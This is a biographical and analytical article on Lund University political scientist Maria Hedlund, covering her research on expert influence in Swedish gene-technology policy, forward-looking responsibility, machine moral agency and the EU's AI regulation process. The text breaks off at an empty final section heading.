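# Maria Hedlund: Lund University political scientist of expertise, responsibility and AI

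## Education, posts at Lund and the questions behind the research

Maria Hedlund is a political scientist at Lund University. She studies how experts shape political decisions on new technology, and what that influence means for democracy. Her early research was on gene technology and the committees that advise Swedish governments on medical ethics. She later turned to artificial intelligence, often writing with the philosopher Erik Persson about who should be responsible for the direction of its development.

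Hedlund is a senior lecturer and docent (a Swedish academic qualification above the doctorate, usually translated as associate professor) at Lund University's Department of Political Science, where she also coordinates the master's course "AI in Society". The university lists her main fields as democratic theory, policy processes and critical public administration. On her staff page, she places her research within "the classical dilemma between democracy and expertise", a theme that covers more of her career than AI does. The department's *For media* list of experts willing to comment has no heading for technology. It includes her under democracy and under management, where her subject is expert influence in politics.

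### From local democracy to new technology

Hedlund's first publication, in 2001, was a three-page piece in the Swedish political science journal *Statsvetenskaplig tidskrift*. It examined how the leader pages of five Swedish daily newspapers wrote that spring about Attac, a movement that campaigned for a tax on currency trading. Hedlund used the case to test the economist Albert O. Hirschman's theory of reaction. Hirschman held that opponents of reform keep returning to the same few arguments: that the change will backfire, achieve nothing, or endanger what earlier reforms have won.

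Hedlund then wrote *Demokrati för politiker?* ("Democracy for politicians?", 2002), a report on citizen participation and the roles of municipal politicians in two southern counties, Skåne and Kalmar. She wrote it for a project on regionalisation and multilevel democracy. A 2005 conference paper comes closer to her later work on expertise. Its Swedish title translates roughly as "Obstacles to democratic influence: on the art of exercising power by defining problems off the democratic agenda".

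Hedlund received her doctorate from Lund in 2007, with a thesis on expert influence over Swedish legislation on medical gene technology. In 2009–2010 she joined a research theme at the Pufendorf Institute, Lund's centre for advanced study, which brings researchers from different faculties together to work on one subject for a limited time. The theme was epigenetics, the study of how gene activity can change without changes to the DNA sequence. She held a postdoctoral post at Lund from 2011 to 2012.

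In 2012 Hedlund became an Excellent Teaching Practitioner, a distinction Lund gives for teaching. The same year she and several colleagues presented a paper on information literacy at the university's development conference. Lund's publication list for 2012 also includes her article "Epigenetic Responsibility", the first of her titles to contain the word "responsibility", which recurs throughout her papers on AI.

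Two more Pufendorf themes came later, "A Plurality of Lives" in 2016–2017 and one in 2022 on synthetic biology, the design of new biological parts and organisms. In 2017 Hedlund contributed a chapter on responsibility for AI to a Swedish book about extraterrestrial, synthetic and artificial life. Her earliest listed publication with Persson, a 2019 article with many co-authors, also discusses the plurality of lives. From 2019 to 2023 she led a project on responsibility for AI development, funded by the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation. In 2022 she co-wrote a poster on whether synthetic biology could be a sustainable answer to the climate crisis.

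### Teaching and public roles

Lund's Graduate School Board approved the course "AI in Society" in November 2019, and the first syllabus, Lund University's *AI in Society* (2019), took effect in autumn 2020. The course is worth 15 credits, about two months of full-time study. It was first offered as an option within four master's programmes, including Global Studies and Development Studies. The current syllabus, Lund University's *AI in Society* (2025), also opens it to other programmes in the humanities and social sciences. Applicants need a first degree in a social science or the equivalent, but no programming or mathematics. Most of the credits come from a paper for which each student formulates a research problem and carries out a small study.

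The course's themes are the use and misuse of AI, its intended and unintended effects, governance and regulation, and international relations. The autumn 2024 course description, Lund University's *AI in Society*, gives little space to superintelligence, on the ground that most researchers did not see it as an immediate threat or as a threat at all. It treats job losses, biased data and distorted public debate as more urgent. Several of its questions are close to Hedlund's own, including what happens to democratic accountability when AI systems advise policymakers and how to bring people other than technical experts into policymaking on AI. The description is unsigned, so it is weak evidence of her personal views, but it shows how directly her research subject feeds into the course she runs.

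She has also taught about AI online. In 2021 she, Persson and three colleagues wrote about the challenges of building an open online course on the ethical and social aspects of AI. Coursera, an online course platform, describes her as a researcher on experts and democracy who moved from policymaking on gene technology to AI and responsibility.

Outside teaching, Hedlund takes part in AI Lund, an open network for research, education and innovation that the university coordinates. In 2021 she, Axhamn, Larsson and four others wrote *Yttrande över Europeiska kommissionens förslag till förordning om harmoniserade regler*, a formal response to the European Commission's proposal for an AI regulation. Their fields ranged from business law to cell biology.

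In the spring of 2024 Lund University also listed Hedlund as a member of the reference group to Komet, the Swedish government's committee on technological innovation and ethics, and as a participant in Samtech, a social science think tank that discusses digitisation, AI and robotics. The university gave no dates for either role, and by the spring of 2026 her staff page no longer mentioned them. The Komet role placed her close to the kind of advisory body whose influence she studies.

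### Citizens and users in public transport

Her latest listed project is about mobility as a service (MaaS), the idea that a traveller should be able to plan and pay for a whole journey, by bus, train, hire bike or shared car, through one digital service. The project has little to do with AI. K2, Sweden's national knowledge centre for public transport, funded it. Lund dates the project to 2024, while Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, a partner, dates it to 2023–2024.

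Chalmers' *Translating innovation into everyday practices* starts from a disappointment. Public transport bodies took up the idea with enthusiasm and ran pilots, often built around the launch of an app, but seamless travel did not follow. The researchers do not call this a failure, because they assume that a pilot leaves something behind in the organisations that ran it, such as new services or a greater capacity to innovate, which studies of the app alone will miss.

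They therefore set out to find how organisations translate and adapt MaaS locally, and how they consider what users want. The project begins with two Swedish regions, Skåne and Västra Götaland, and draws on documents, important events and interviews with key actors. Chalmers adds four cases from other countries, which the team chose for their links to the public sector and focus on users.

The second of those questions connects the project with the rest of Hedlund's work. In 2025 K2 published *Med medborgare eller för användare?* ("With citizens or for users?"), a working paper by Mukhtar-Landgren, Sochor and colleagues. Hedlund is third of the five authors. The paper offers a framework for, and a study of, how people are brought into the development of future mobility.

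The two halves of that title describe different relationships. A transport company that designs *for users* wants to know what they would like and whether they will pay, and a survey or a test group may be enough to find out. Planning *with citizens* means treating them as people with a say in what a public body builds, including those who will never download the app. A service can do well by the first standard and badly by the second, and even the first is hard to take for granted. In *MaaS is user centric, or is it?*, Sarasini examined four pilots in Gothenburg to see how far their developers had considered users' needs and how shortcomings there might affect MaaS more widely.

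### Democracy and expertise

The same concern with who gets a say lies behind the central dilemma of Hedlund's research, which is that a modern democracy treats its citizens as equals but needs expertise that only a few of them have. Each citizen has one vote, however much they know, and those who govern have to answer to the governed. Expertise takes years to acquire, and people without it cannot easily check what experts tell them. Yet a parliament cannot sensibly legislate on the genetic testing of embryos without learning from experts what the tests detect.

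Experts who advise politicians supply facts, but they also choose which options to examine and which risks to count. The textbook division of labour, in which experts advise and politicians decide, therefore works less well than it sounds. A minister who cannot judge the advice can accept or ignore it, but is poorly placed to correct it. Elected politicians then still make the formal decision, but their advisers have settled much of its substance. And if everyone comes to regard an issue as technical, voters may never get to consider it as a political question.

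Hedlund's *Why are expert committee deliberations in need of democratic control?* (2011) set out common complaints against advisory committees. Governments rarely appoint the members transparently, and the members are normally not democratically accountable. Hedlund's *Why does inclusion of political representatives in advisory expert committees hamper democracy?*, also from 2011, argues against seating politicians on the committees as a remedy, as its title indicates.

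There is a reasonable case for deferring to experts. People trust bridge engineers every day without feeling less free, and a committee that had to please voters might bend its findings. The case is stronger on questions of fact, where deference does little harm to democracy. A geneticist can say how often a test gives the wrong result. But whether parents should be allowed to use that test to choose between embryos is a question of values, which the geneticist has no better claim to decide than anyone else. The same problem applies to specialists in ethics. Hedlund (2014), in *Ethics expertise in political regulation of biomedicine*, separates skill in analysing moral problems from knowledge of the right moral answer, and credits ethics experts only with the skill.

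In *Democratic expert influence through bioethical advisory commissions?*, Hedlund (2010) argued that because gene technology may affect the whole of society, decisions about it should be democratically legitimate in every respect, including the work of advisory committees. A vote in parliament at the end of the process is therefore not enough. She held that legitimacy matters both for the sake of democratic values and because it improves the quality of political decisions.

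The first of these grounds is a claim of principle, so it holds even if a closed committee gives excellent advice. The second is a claim about practice, which a defender of closed committees could challenge with examples of good decisions. If the second claim is true, the dilemma is milder than it looks, because opening up expert advice would serve knowledge as well as equality.

### Two kinds of responsibility

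New technology makes the dilemma harder because many important choices are made early, when few people outside the laboratory understand them and nobody has yet been harmed. People usually discuss responsibility by starting with a harm and looking for someone to blame, which is little help at that stage. Hedlund's work on AI relies on a distinction that avoids this problem.

*Backward-looking responsibility* means deserving blame or praise for something that has already happened. *Forward-looking responsibility* is an obligation to make sure that some future state of affairs comes about, whoever caused the present one. Hedlund and Persson (2025) define the forward-looking kind similarly in *Distribution of responsibility for AI development*.

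Suppose a guest carelessly knocks a glass onto the kitchen floor and breaks it. The guest is to blame, which is backward-looking responsibility. Forward-looking responsibility is the task of making sure no one steps on the pieces. It falls most naturally to the host, who did nothing wrong but knows where the broom is and which child is barefoot.

The host has a forward-looking responsibility to make sure the floor is safe, and may either sweep up or ask someone else to do it. If the host does neither and the child cuts a foot, the host is then also to blame, which is a backward-looking responsibility.

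It is fairly obvious who should act in the kitchen, but not with a technology that thousands of people in many countries are building. The definition does not settle who should have the obligation, why they should have it, or which future they should bring about. Hedlund and Persson are concerned with a future for AI that is both safe and democratic, and they start from the observation that the people involved in developing the technology could steer it that way. Many of those people are experts. Making them responsible for the future of AI may give the task to capable people, but it may also give more power to a group that citizens did not choose and cannot easily check.

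## Experts in Swedish policy on genes, bioethics and the pandemic

In her doctoral thesis, *Demokratiska genvägar* ("Democratic shortcuts"), Hedlund (2007) followed the conflict between democracy and expertise through twenty-five years of Swedish lawmaking on medical gene technology. She asked what should characterise a democratic decision-making process and how far the Swedish process met that standard. The government ordered the first inquiry in 1981. Sweden's first laws on the subject took effect in 1991, and a new act on genetic integrity followed on 1 July 2006. Each revision allowed more than the one before, and by the end Sweden had some of the most liberal rules in the world.

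### Two tests of a democratic process

Hedlund began with representative democracy and added the demands that citizens' perspectives be visible and that decision-makers reason in the open. She derived her tests from these demands. *Opportunities of expression* exist when people have a reasonable chance to state their views and at least sometimes use it. *Responsivity* measures how decision-makers treat those views. At the lowest level they ignore a view, a little higher they note it but dismiss it without a reason, and at the highest they answer it with an explicit argument.

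A government does not show responsivity merely by granting a request. If it did, Hedlund points out, it could become more democratic by granting any request from anyone. A ministry that quietly does what a group of doctors asks therefore scores badly on responsivity, because nobody else learns why it did so.

Both tests depend on who defines the problem. Hedlund considers problem definition the most important stage in policymaking because it implies which solutions are relevant. She calls a definition that governs the whole process "authoritative". The process is most democratic when people can challenge that definition and get an answer.

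To apply the tests, she reconstructed the process from government instructions, inquiry reports, consultation responses, bills and parliamentary records. She divided it into nine rounds, each ending when the participants settled on some combination of problem and solution or the issue petered out. She also carried out 21 interviews in 2005 and 2006 with politicians, inquiry members, ethics advisers and officials. Several central figures declined to take part, and she based no conclusion on interviews alone.

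### Where the experts gained influence

Most Swedish bills start with a committee of inquiry that the government appoints. Agencies and organisations comment on the committee's report before the government drafts the law. Hedlund found that the experts' main advantage was in defining the problems that this process would deal with.

Embryonic stem cell research is the clearest example. The Swedish Research Council told the government that the research needed support in law. The government accepted that framing and hurriedly extended the instructions of a committee already working on genetic integrity. This turned a dispute about using human embryos into a matter of legal drafting. Several legal bodies, and a Christian Democrat on the committee, wanted parliament to decide whether such research should take place. The government replied that the research was medically promising, but did not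 address who should decide.

Swedish law on heritable changes to human genes shifted. Sweden prohibited gene therapy on reproductive cells in 1991, before anyone could carry it out, because of the long-term risks. After contact with medical experts, the committee on genetic integrity later proposed allowing research to develop the method. The government went further and proposed removing the prohibition from the statute and leaving the matter to research ethics committees, on which researchers held a majority. Several consulted bodies feared unforeseeable effects on later generations, and Hedlund found no reply to these concerns.

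Another case concerned parents of a seriously ill child who want a second child with matching tissue as a donor. Doctors can test embryos for a match before implantation. The committee said the question needed more study, and the bodies consulted agreed. The Swedish National Council on Medical Ethics (Smer), a permanent advisory body that dates from 1985, had also withheld its support, but it then endorsed cautious use in its consultation response, and the government followed. Nobody else could comment on the council's new position. One of the doctors who argued for the method in the media was an adviser to Smer, and another had addressed one of its meetings.

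Involuntary childlessness was the definition with the widest reach. Policymakers treated it as a problem for medicine to solve, which lent legitimacy to embryo research. Adoption came up early and then disappeared. *Closed doors when experts make decisions* (Oredsson, 2007), a press release about the thesis, gives this as Hedlund's example of how a technical perspective hides other issues.

Some decisions went better. Rules on genetic information, such as whether an insurer may ask about a test, took well over a decade to make. The delay gave insurers, clinicians and members of parliament time to raise concerns, which the government eventually answered with a full argument and a law. The government also dropped its own proposal on who could donate eggs when most of the bodies it consulted opposed it.

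### The verdict and its evidence

Hedlund concluded that the process was driven by experts and only partly democratic. People with access to politics could express a wide range of views, including critical ones. But decision-makers mostly answered those who accepted the authoritative definition of the problem, and almost everyone who spoke belonged to a political, scientific or media elite. One committee had suggested a technology council on the Danish model, where experts, politicians and citizens could talk. Smer objected that the committee had exceeded its instructions, and nobody took up the idea itself.

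Hedlund's evidence is weakest for what she calls invisible expert influence. When the government changed its position without explanation and the new position matched what doctors wanted, she inferred that doctors had probably influenced it. But ministers may have had other motives. Hedlund herself suspects that the health ministry agreed to let researchers create embryos partly to keep control of the stem cell issue. Her complaint that the government gave no reasons is valid whatever its motives were.

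She also studied only one process, and she acknowledges she could not tell whether ordinary citizens were absent because of the experts or because Swedish national politics generally works that way.

The philosopher Christian Munthe had earlier studied one part of the same process, the guidelines on testing embryos. He too found that practitioners had steered policy to their own advantage, but he proposed giving independent experts a larger role. That might correct for doctors' professional interest in a decision, but it would do little to include citizens, who are absent from the process Hedlund describes.

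### Politicians and ethicists on committees

Smer's voting members are politicians, advised by scientists and ethicists. In the thesis, Hedlund argued that this arrangement gave it a democratic footing that most similar European bodies lacked. Participants said they spoke frankly and judged arguments regardless of the speaker's position, though one said that everything happened with the curtain up, but in a closed room.

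In her 2010 chapter on Swedish bioethical commissions, Hedlund treated the council's closed way of working as its main weakness. She concluded that it had connected politicians, civil servants and scientists during the legislation on embryo testing, but had almost no connection with public opinion. She thought it should have worked more openly and heard more perspectives. Her thesis had already suggested modest steps, such as meetings with citizens and panel debates before an audience.

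In 2011 Hedlund took a harder line at a Nordic conference, where she presented the paper on why seating politicians on expert committees hampers democracy. The thesis offers some support for that view. When members of parliament asked for a broader ethical debate on gene technology, the government repeatedly answered that this was Smer's job. Having politicians on the council plausibly made that answer easier to give, since elected representatives seemed to have dealt with the matter already.

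In the other 2011 paper, given at a European political science conference, Hedlund called for democratic control of expert committees, especially ethical ones. Her 2014 article helps explain why ethics needs special attention. An ethicist can explain what follows about embryo research if only consequences matter, or if every embryo has rights, but that skill does not settle which position is right. Hedlund argued that governments still press bioethics councils for a consensus on questions of value. In seeking one, the members turn their skill in analysis into a supposed expertise in what is right.

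Technical advice also needs some democratic control, because experts can present their own values as facts. But when the government asks for an ethical recommendation, it is asking for a value judgement. A council could avoid making that judgement itself by setting out the competing positions and leaving the choice to politicians and the public.

Hedlund (2023) argues in *Ethicisation and Reliance on Ethics Expertise* that even if objective moral truths exist, moral disagreement makes it impossible to identify the people who know them. She takes this argument from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron to answer those who might say that some people know more than others about right and wrong. She also answers the objection that a recommendation is not a decision, arguing that politicians who ask for moral recommendations are likely to base their decisions on them.

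### When policymakers turn to ethics

*Ethicisation* is the tendency to frame problems as ethical, possibly at the expense of their economic, legal or political aspects. There is still a good case for consulting ethicists. Politicians regulating embryo research or AI need to know what each position commits them to, and trained philosophers are better at working that out than most ministers. An ethicist who only clarifies the options doesn't take decisions away from voters, and may show them that both sides of a dispute have reasonable grounds.

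Hedlund accepts this role for ethicists, but she worries about how governments and companies use ethical advice once they have asked for it. *Under-reliance* occurs when they don't act on the advice, and sometimes use it as an alibi. *Over-reliance* occurs when the mere existence of advice makes an issue seem settled, so that other concerns are no longer considered.

Hedlund's example of under-reliance in biotechnology is the European Union's directive on patents for biological inventions. The European Commission proposed it in 1988, but objections to patenting human material delayed its adoption until 1998. In the meantime, the Commission created an ethics group. One of its six original members was a philosopher, and the rest came from law and genetics. The group could advise on general principles but not on particular patents. Hedlund cites other researchers who doubt that the directive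 would have passed without the group's approval. She concludes that the Commission may have wanted to calm the public more than to get the best ethical advice.

Ethics guidelines for AI illustrate both failures. One inventory listed 173 sets by April 2020. Few have any means of enforcement, so a company can publish principles without changing what it does. Developers tend to work on the principles that suit a technical solution, such as making automated decisions explainable. A review of 84 guidelines found that 70 had no principle on environmental sustainability, and guidelines rarely mention the badly paid workers who label training data. A reader who assumes that ethicists have covered everything may conclude that the missing subjects are not ethical questions.

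The distinction between under-reliance and over-reliance is less clear-cut than the examples suggest. Hedlund treats the single philosopher in the patent group as a sign of under-reliance. Yet she suggests that the Commission's expert group on AI, with three academic ethicists among its 52 members, shows over-reliance, because the Commission expected so few people to supply all the ethics needed. She draws opposite conclusions from similar facts, though she allows that both can apply at once. Her stronger point is that guidelines usually start from how to make AI acceptable to society, when policymakers could first ask what society needs and whether a given system should exist.

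### Who should act on epigenetic harm

Epigenetics, which Hedlund had first worked on at the Pufendorf Institute, made the question of responsibility more personal. In one common epigenetic mechanism, a small chemical unit attaches to a gene and makes it inactive. Environment and lifestyle can trigger such changes, and some may pass to later generations, though the evidence for this was uncertain when Hedlund took up the subject. One study of babies born around the Dutch famine of 1944–1945 reported that they were smaller than average and that the effect could last two generations, but the findings were hard to reproduce.

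People do not choose their genes, so others do not normally blame them for the results. But an epigenetic change may have a traceable source, such as a habit or a polluted neighbourhood, so anyone who thinks only in terms of blame may hold individuals responsible for their own health and that of their descendants.

In her 2012 article on epigenetic responsibility, Hedlund argued that holding individuals responsible would place a heavy burden on people whose circumstances leave them little choice. A tenant beside a polluting factory may know the danger but be unable to afford to move. She proposed forward-looking responsibility instead, and gave it mainly to political authorities. She based this on the *position principle*, the view that those best placed to prevent or repair a harm should be responsible for doing so. A government, unlike the tenant, can restrict the factory's emissions. This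 approach relieves disadvantaged people of some, but not all, of the responsibility.

Hedlund (2024) argues in *AI and Epigenetic Responsibility* that groups organised to act with a purpose, such as states and companies, can qualify as moral agents, and that some harms are beyond any individual's power to prevent. Whether a collective can bear moral responsibility is debatable, since a state does not care about its actions as a person does. Hedlund also concedes that people knew long before epigenetics that environment affects health, and that welfare states took responsibility for it without waiting for the molecular evidence. Epigenetics therefore mainly strengthens an existing case for public action.

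The 2024 chapter adds a discussion of machine learning, which can find patterns in epigenetic data and help doctors predict disease. Machine learning also supports personalised medicine, which fits prevention and treatment to each patient. This tends to shift responsibility back onto the individual, contrary to the 2012 argument. However, an algorithm can detect a pattern without showing whether an epigenetic change caused a disease or resulted from it, and a system trained only on images of white skin will perform poorly at finding cancer on dark skin.

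Hedlund concludes that these tools increase the responsibility of several kinds of experts, who will have to work together. She argues that health professionals in particular must take on forward-looking responsibilities for handling the relation between the AI-assisted analysis and the patient. The position principle is hard to apply to them, however, because they are well placed to explain a result to the patient but often not to check how the system produced it.

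### The pandemic response

*The making of a Swedish strategy* (2022) also examines expert influence on public health. Hedlund wrote it with Tobias Olofsson, Shai Mulinari, Åsa Knaggård and Andreas Vilhelmsson for a journal of qualitative health research. They attribute the Swedish Public Health Agency's pandemic response to its organisational culture. In her thesis, Hedlund had mostly looked at what happens when expert advice enters politics. The explanation from culture concerns how shared habits and assumptions within an expert body can shape its advice before politicians receive it.

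## The turn to AI and the study of EU regulation

Hedlund began working on AI through "A Plurality of Lives", a Pufendorf Institute theme in the academic year 2016–2017 on how people would respond to life with a separate origin from their own. Researchers might find such life on another planet, create it in a laboratory, or build machines with abilities that only living things had shown before. Erik Persson, a practical philosopher at Lund whose main field is applied ethics, led the group. Its twelve members came from twelve disciplines, including astronomy, chemistry, law and Hedlund's own political science, and worked together one day a week.

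In *How Will the Emerging Plurality of Lives Change How We Conceive of*, Persson, Abbott and colleagues (2019) wrote that policymakers would rely heavily on experts in this field, although the decisions would concern all humanity. They warned that experts might dominate at the expense of citizens, a concern Hedlund's thesis had raised about gene technology.

The group also published a book in Swedish for a general audience and gave copies to high school students. Persson and the biologist Jessica Abbott edited the book, *Artificiell intelligens*. In her chapter, Hedlund (2017) asked whose responsibility AI is. She examined political initiatives on robots and AI to see how decision-makers and their advisers reasoned about ethics, democracy and responsibility. One problem she discussed was how hard it is to make truly democratic decisions about a technology that so few people understand.

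### The Wallenberg project and the online course

The theme led to a project by Hedlund and Persson, which the Marianne and Marcus Wallenberg Foundation funded from 1 July 2019 to 30 June 2023. They set out to learn how different ways of distributing forward-looking responsibility for AI today would affect AI's long-term development. They planned to identify realistic scenarios for who should do what, when and under which circumstances, and then compare them on safety, democracy and the promotion of AI development.

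These criteria can conflict. If a few leading companies were responsible for keeping AI safe, they might do it well and keep development moving, but citizens would have little say. A public vote on every powerful new system would give citizens more influence but would probably slow development. The project description, Lund University's *How will different distributions of responsibility affect the long-term development of Artificial Intelligence?*, does not rank the three criteria and treats the choice of a distribution as a matter for discussion that depends on how people value each one. Hedlund wrote several papers with Persson as part of the project, and its grant also paid for her own study of EU regulation.

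During the same years, Hedlund and Persson taught an online course on AI ethics with the psychologist Lena Lindström. Persson, Hedlund and colleagues (2021) explain in *Some challenges in connection with the construction of a Massive Open Online Course* that the Swedish government commissioned the course as part of a large investment to make Sweden competitive in AI. They designed it mainly for people who have to deal with AI at work but haven't studied it. The course takes four weeks, is free unless the student wants a diploma, and covers biased algorithms, surveillance, democracy, machine consciousness, responsibility and the control of intelligent machines.

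In *AI: Ethical and Societal Challenges*, a set of seminar slides about the course, Hedlund and Persson (2022) consider who might be to blame for an incident at a fair in Nevada that involved a car and a pedestrian robot. Their candidates include both machines, the manufacturers, the person in the car, the fair's organisers and the state's lawmakers. They treat the ability to influence AI as the basic requirement for forward-looking responsibility. But many people and organisations have some influence, so that requirement alone does not determine how to divide the responsibility among them.

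### Whether a machine can be responsible

Hedlund wrote about the first two candidates on that list, the car and the robot, in a Swedish political science journal. In *När maskiner fattar beslut* ("When machines make decisions"), Hedlund (2020) asked whether a machine can be responsible for its decisions, and if so under what conditions. In January 2017 the European Parliament's legal affairs committee had already proposed giving robots the status of "electronic persons", so that the law could hold them responsible for damage. The European Commission did not take up the proposal.

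Hedlund began with the conditions for holding a human being morally responsible. A person is responsible for an outcome only if they caused it, understood or should have understood what their action would lead to, were aware of its moral nature, and could have acted otherwise.

Hedlund first compared AI with human experts, since both are very good at one narrow task. In the textbook division of labour, experts are not responsible for decisions that politicians base on their advice. Hedlund disagreed, because a recommendation always contains some value judgement. Some Swedish municipalities already used software to make recommendations in addiction care or decisions on social benefits. Unlike a human caseworker, the software cannot take account of circumstances that its formula leaves out. It therefore does not share the responsibility, which requires being able to act otherwise.

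Much of the disagreement about more advanced machines comes from two uses of the word "autonomous". Engineers call a machine autonomous if it carries out its task without human guidance, even when a person chose the task. Philosophers usually mean the capacity to choose one's own goals and act on them. A self-driving car can be autonomous in the first sense but not the second.

Functionalist arguments are based only on how a machine behaves. The philosopher John Sullins, whom Hedlund discusses at length, holds that a robot can be a moral agent without being conscious. It must be significantly independent of its programmers, and people must be able to interpret its behaviour as intended to do good or harm and as showing responsibility towards others. A care robot that consistently acted as if it believed it should look after its patients could qualify. The legal scholar Migle Laukyte reaches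 a similar conclusion by comparing machines with organised groups. If a company can count as a person because of what it does in society, a sufficiently capable machine might too.

Critics of this view focus on what lies behind the behaviour. Some hold that morality grows out of caring about oneself and others, and that a machine without a living body does not care in this way. The philosophers Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä argue that even a robot with every capacity that moral agency requires would get its values from its makers, so those values would not be its own in the way responsibility demands.

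Hedlund sided with the critics. She concluded that no one could meaningfully hold a machine responsible unless it was conscious and also met the ordinary conditions of knowledge and freedom. Until then, people are responsible for what machines do. She also saw a practical difficulty with requiring consciousness, since a machine might act as if it were conscious without being so, and the company selling it might want customers to believe it was.

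Her conclusion does not fully account for Hakli and Mäkelä's argument. If a robot's values are not its own because a company installed them, becoming conscious would not obviously make them its own. A conscious machine might then suffer under punishment without deserving it. Both arguments still support her conclusion about machines that are not conscious.

### A gap in responsibility, or many responsible people

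If the machine is not responsible, nobody may be, which the philosopher Andreas Matthias called a *responsibility gap*. Hedlund uses his example of Aibo, a toy robot that can learn new ways of walking. It learns that galloping over a thick Persian carpet saves battery power, then collides with a small child and injures them. The manufacturer could not have predicted the gallop, and the parents had only put a toy in their flat. Matthias argues that makers and users of learning machines cannot be morally responsible for behaviour they cannot foresee, and that law and moral practice need to deal with the gap.

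Sebastian Köhler and two colleagues deny that there is a responsibility gap. They argue that although nobody controls the machine while it runs, somebody put it in a situation where they knew it would act on its own. Difficulty in working out who is responsible, and to what degree, shows in their view only that responsibility is *blurred* among many people, such as developers, programmers, distributors, users and policymakers.

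If there is a responsibility gap, an investigator could know every fact about the accident and still find no one who met the conditions for blame. When responsibility is blurred, several people meet those conditions to some degree, and the next step is to work out each person's share.

Köhler's argument is persuasive when the people who release a machine know roughly what it might do. It is weaker for Aibo, because knowledge is one of Hedlund's conditions for responsibility and nobody knew about the gallop. One could reply that selling an unpredictable machine to families with small children is itself a fault. Forward-looking responsibility makes the dispute less pressing, because the manufacturer can have an obligation to make sure the next version slows down near children whether or not it was to blame for the fall.

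Hedlund ended the article without settling which people should bear the responsibility or how to divide it among them. She took up those questions in her study of the European Union.

### Sixteen documents and three principles

For *Distribution of Forward-Looking Responsibility in the EU Process on AI Regulation*, Hedlund (2022) read sixteen public documents dating from May 2016 to April 2021. Seven came from the European Commission, five from the European Parliament, one from the EU's permanent ethics group and three from the High-Level Expert Group on AI, which the Commission set up in 2018. The expert group published draft ethics guidelines that December and a final version in April 2019, after a public consultation. The Commission followed with a white paper in 2020 and a proposed law, the AI Act, in April 2021.

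Hedlund first skimmed the documents for relevant passages, then reread those passages to see who received which obligations. She chose three of the many issues the documents covered. She used ethics by design to study responsibility for remedying harm. To study responsibility for preventing harm, she used *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human ability across many kinds of task. She used the third issue, competition, to examine the assumptions behind the whole process. As in her thesis, she concentrated on the early stages.

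Whoever receives forward-looking responsibility must be able to make a difference, but many people usually can. Hedlund therefore used three principles to choose among them. Under the *contribution principle*, those who helped cause a bad situation must put it right. Under the *benefit principle*, those who gain from something are responsible for its harmful effects. Under the *position principle*, which she had already applied to epigenetics, those best placed to act are given the task.

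Suppose a recruitment program learns from a company's past hiring decisions and ranks women below equally qualified men. Under the contribution principle, the developer who trained it on those records should correct it, perhaps along with the employer who supplied them. Under the benefit principle, the responsibility falls on the employer, who saves money on recruitment and could pay for regular checks. Under the position principle, a public authority with the power to withdraw the program might have to act, although it did not cause the problem.

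Each principle has a weakness. The contribution principle requires tracing causes through a long chain of developers and companies, and the benefit principle depends on estimating gains that may lie in the future. Hedlund considers the position principle the most effective and potentially the most controversial, because it can hold someone responsible who has no connection to the harm. She found that in AI development, all three principles often assign responsibility to technical experts.

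### Who chooses the values

The High-Level Expert Group proposed ethics by design, which means building ethical norms into the algorithms and architecture of an AI system. The Commission wrote in its white paper that each obligation should go to whoever is "best placed" to address the risk, which is very close to the position principle. For the development phase, the Commission gave developers as its example.

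Hedlund objects that the approach specifies who should build in the values but not who should choose them. Developers who have to make a system fair must first decide what fairness means. Because different groups disagree about that, the responsibility also gives developers influence. Hedlund cites a 2021 global survey in which 91.7 per cent of software developers were men, and notes that a few large companies dominate the market. She argues that the public should take part in deciding which values to build in.

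Defenders of ethics by design can reply, as Hedlund acknowledges, that engineers put values into technology anyway, so it is better to do so openly. But a company can still use a carefully designed system to oppress people or damage the environment, and better code will not prevent that. Her own remedy, public deliberation, is less developed than her criticism. She accepts that agreement on values is hard to reach even within one town, and may not be desirable, but she does not explain how deliberation would then produce an instruction a developer could follow.

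The Commission wanted developers to keep data and processes traceable and providers to monitor high-risk systems after selling them. Hedlund thought this responsibility would be costly in the short run, though a company might use the monitoring to improve its reputation.

### How AGI left the process

In 2017 the Commission said it wanted to address concrete problems and set aside "speculative" ones. The High-Level Expert Group nevertheless raised the possibility of self-improving AGI in its draft guidelines, as a distant development that might conflict with keeping humans responsible. In the final version the group toned this down and added that many considered such concerns unrealistic, but it still advised keeping them in mind. The Commission then proposed a law for problems that one could "reasonably" anticipate in the near future, and did not discuss AGI.

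Hedlund found this odd in a proposal that promised a "future-proof" definition of AI. She argued that even if AGI is very unlikely, the stakes are too high to dismiss the question. All three principles might make AI developers responsible for preventing harm from AGI, since developers have the skills, helped create the technology and could profit from its success. But she thought policymakers should regulate a possible threat to human existence. They could prohibit AGI or pay for research into making it safe, though a prohibition would be hard to enforce and developers without such funding might ignore safety. She therefore wanted regulation combined with efforts to make developers willing to take responsibility for the common good.

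She is less convincing on why AGI disappeared. In her analysis, she suggests that politicians preferred problems within their terms of office and that industry preferred problems with technical solutions. In her conclusion, she is firmer and attributes the change primarily to political actors. Her clearest evidence of political pressure is a complaint from several member states about debates over dystopian uses of AI, but it comes from a document dated January 2018, eleven months before the experts raised AGI. The experts toned it down after the public consultation, which may have had more to do with the change.

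### Competition as the primary value

Hedlund found that throughout the process the institutions repeatedly called for safe and ethical AI, provided that the measures did not hold back innovation. In 2016 a Parliament document suggested that Europe "could" become the global leader. The Commission later spoke of staying in the lead, and the expert group spoke of "responsible competitiveness", the idea that ethics would itself give European companies an advantage.

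She concluded that competition was the primary value and that ethics and responsibility had become means to it. She contrasted this with the dispute over biotechnology patents, because the Commission now promoted ethics as a selling point.

Because of the emphasis on competition, a small developer may lose ground to less careful rivals if it spends heavily on safety, or may neglect safety if it hurries to compete. Hedlund discusses a proposal by the philosophers Ibo van de Poel and Martin Sand for some form of insurance against the risks of innovation. The insurance would reduce the cost of failure to individual innovators, who might then be more willing to learn about risks and prevent them.

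The documents support Hedlund's account of how the institutions justified regulation, but they are weaker evidence of what mattered most to the officials who wrote them. The EU's power to pass such a law rests largely on its authority over the single market, so officials had a legal reason to write about trade and growth. Interviews might have helped to distinguish their motives from legal convention, but Hedlund, who had used interviews in her thesis, did not conduct any for this study.

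She was also studying a process that had not yet produced a binding decision, and she said she could not tell how responsibility would work in practice. She left out parallel work on digital platforms and automated vehicles, although one Commission report on vehicles explicitly discussed forward-looking responsibility.

### From the proposal to the AI Act

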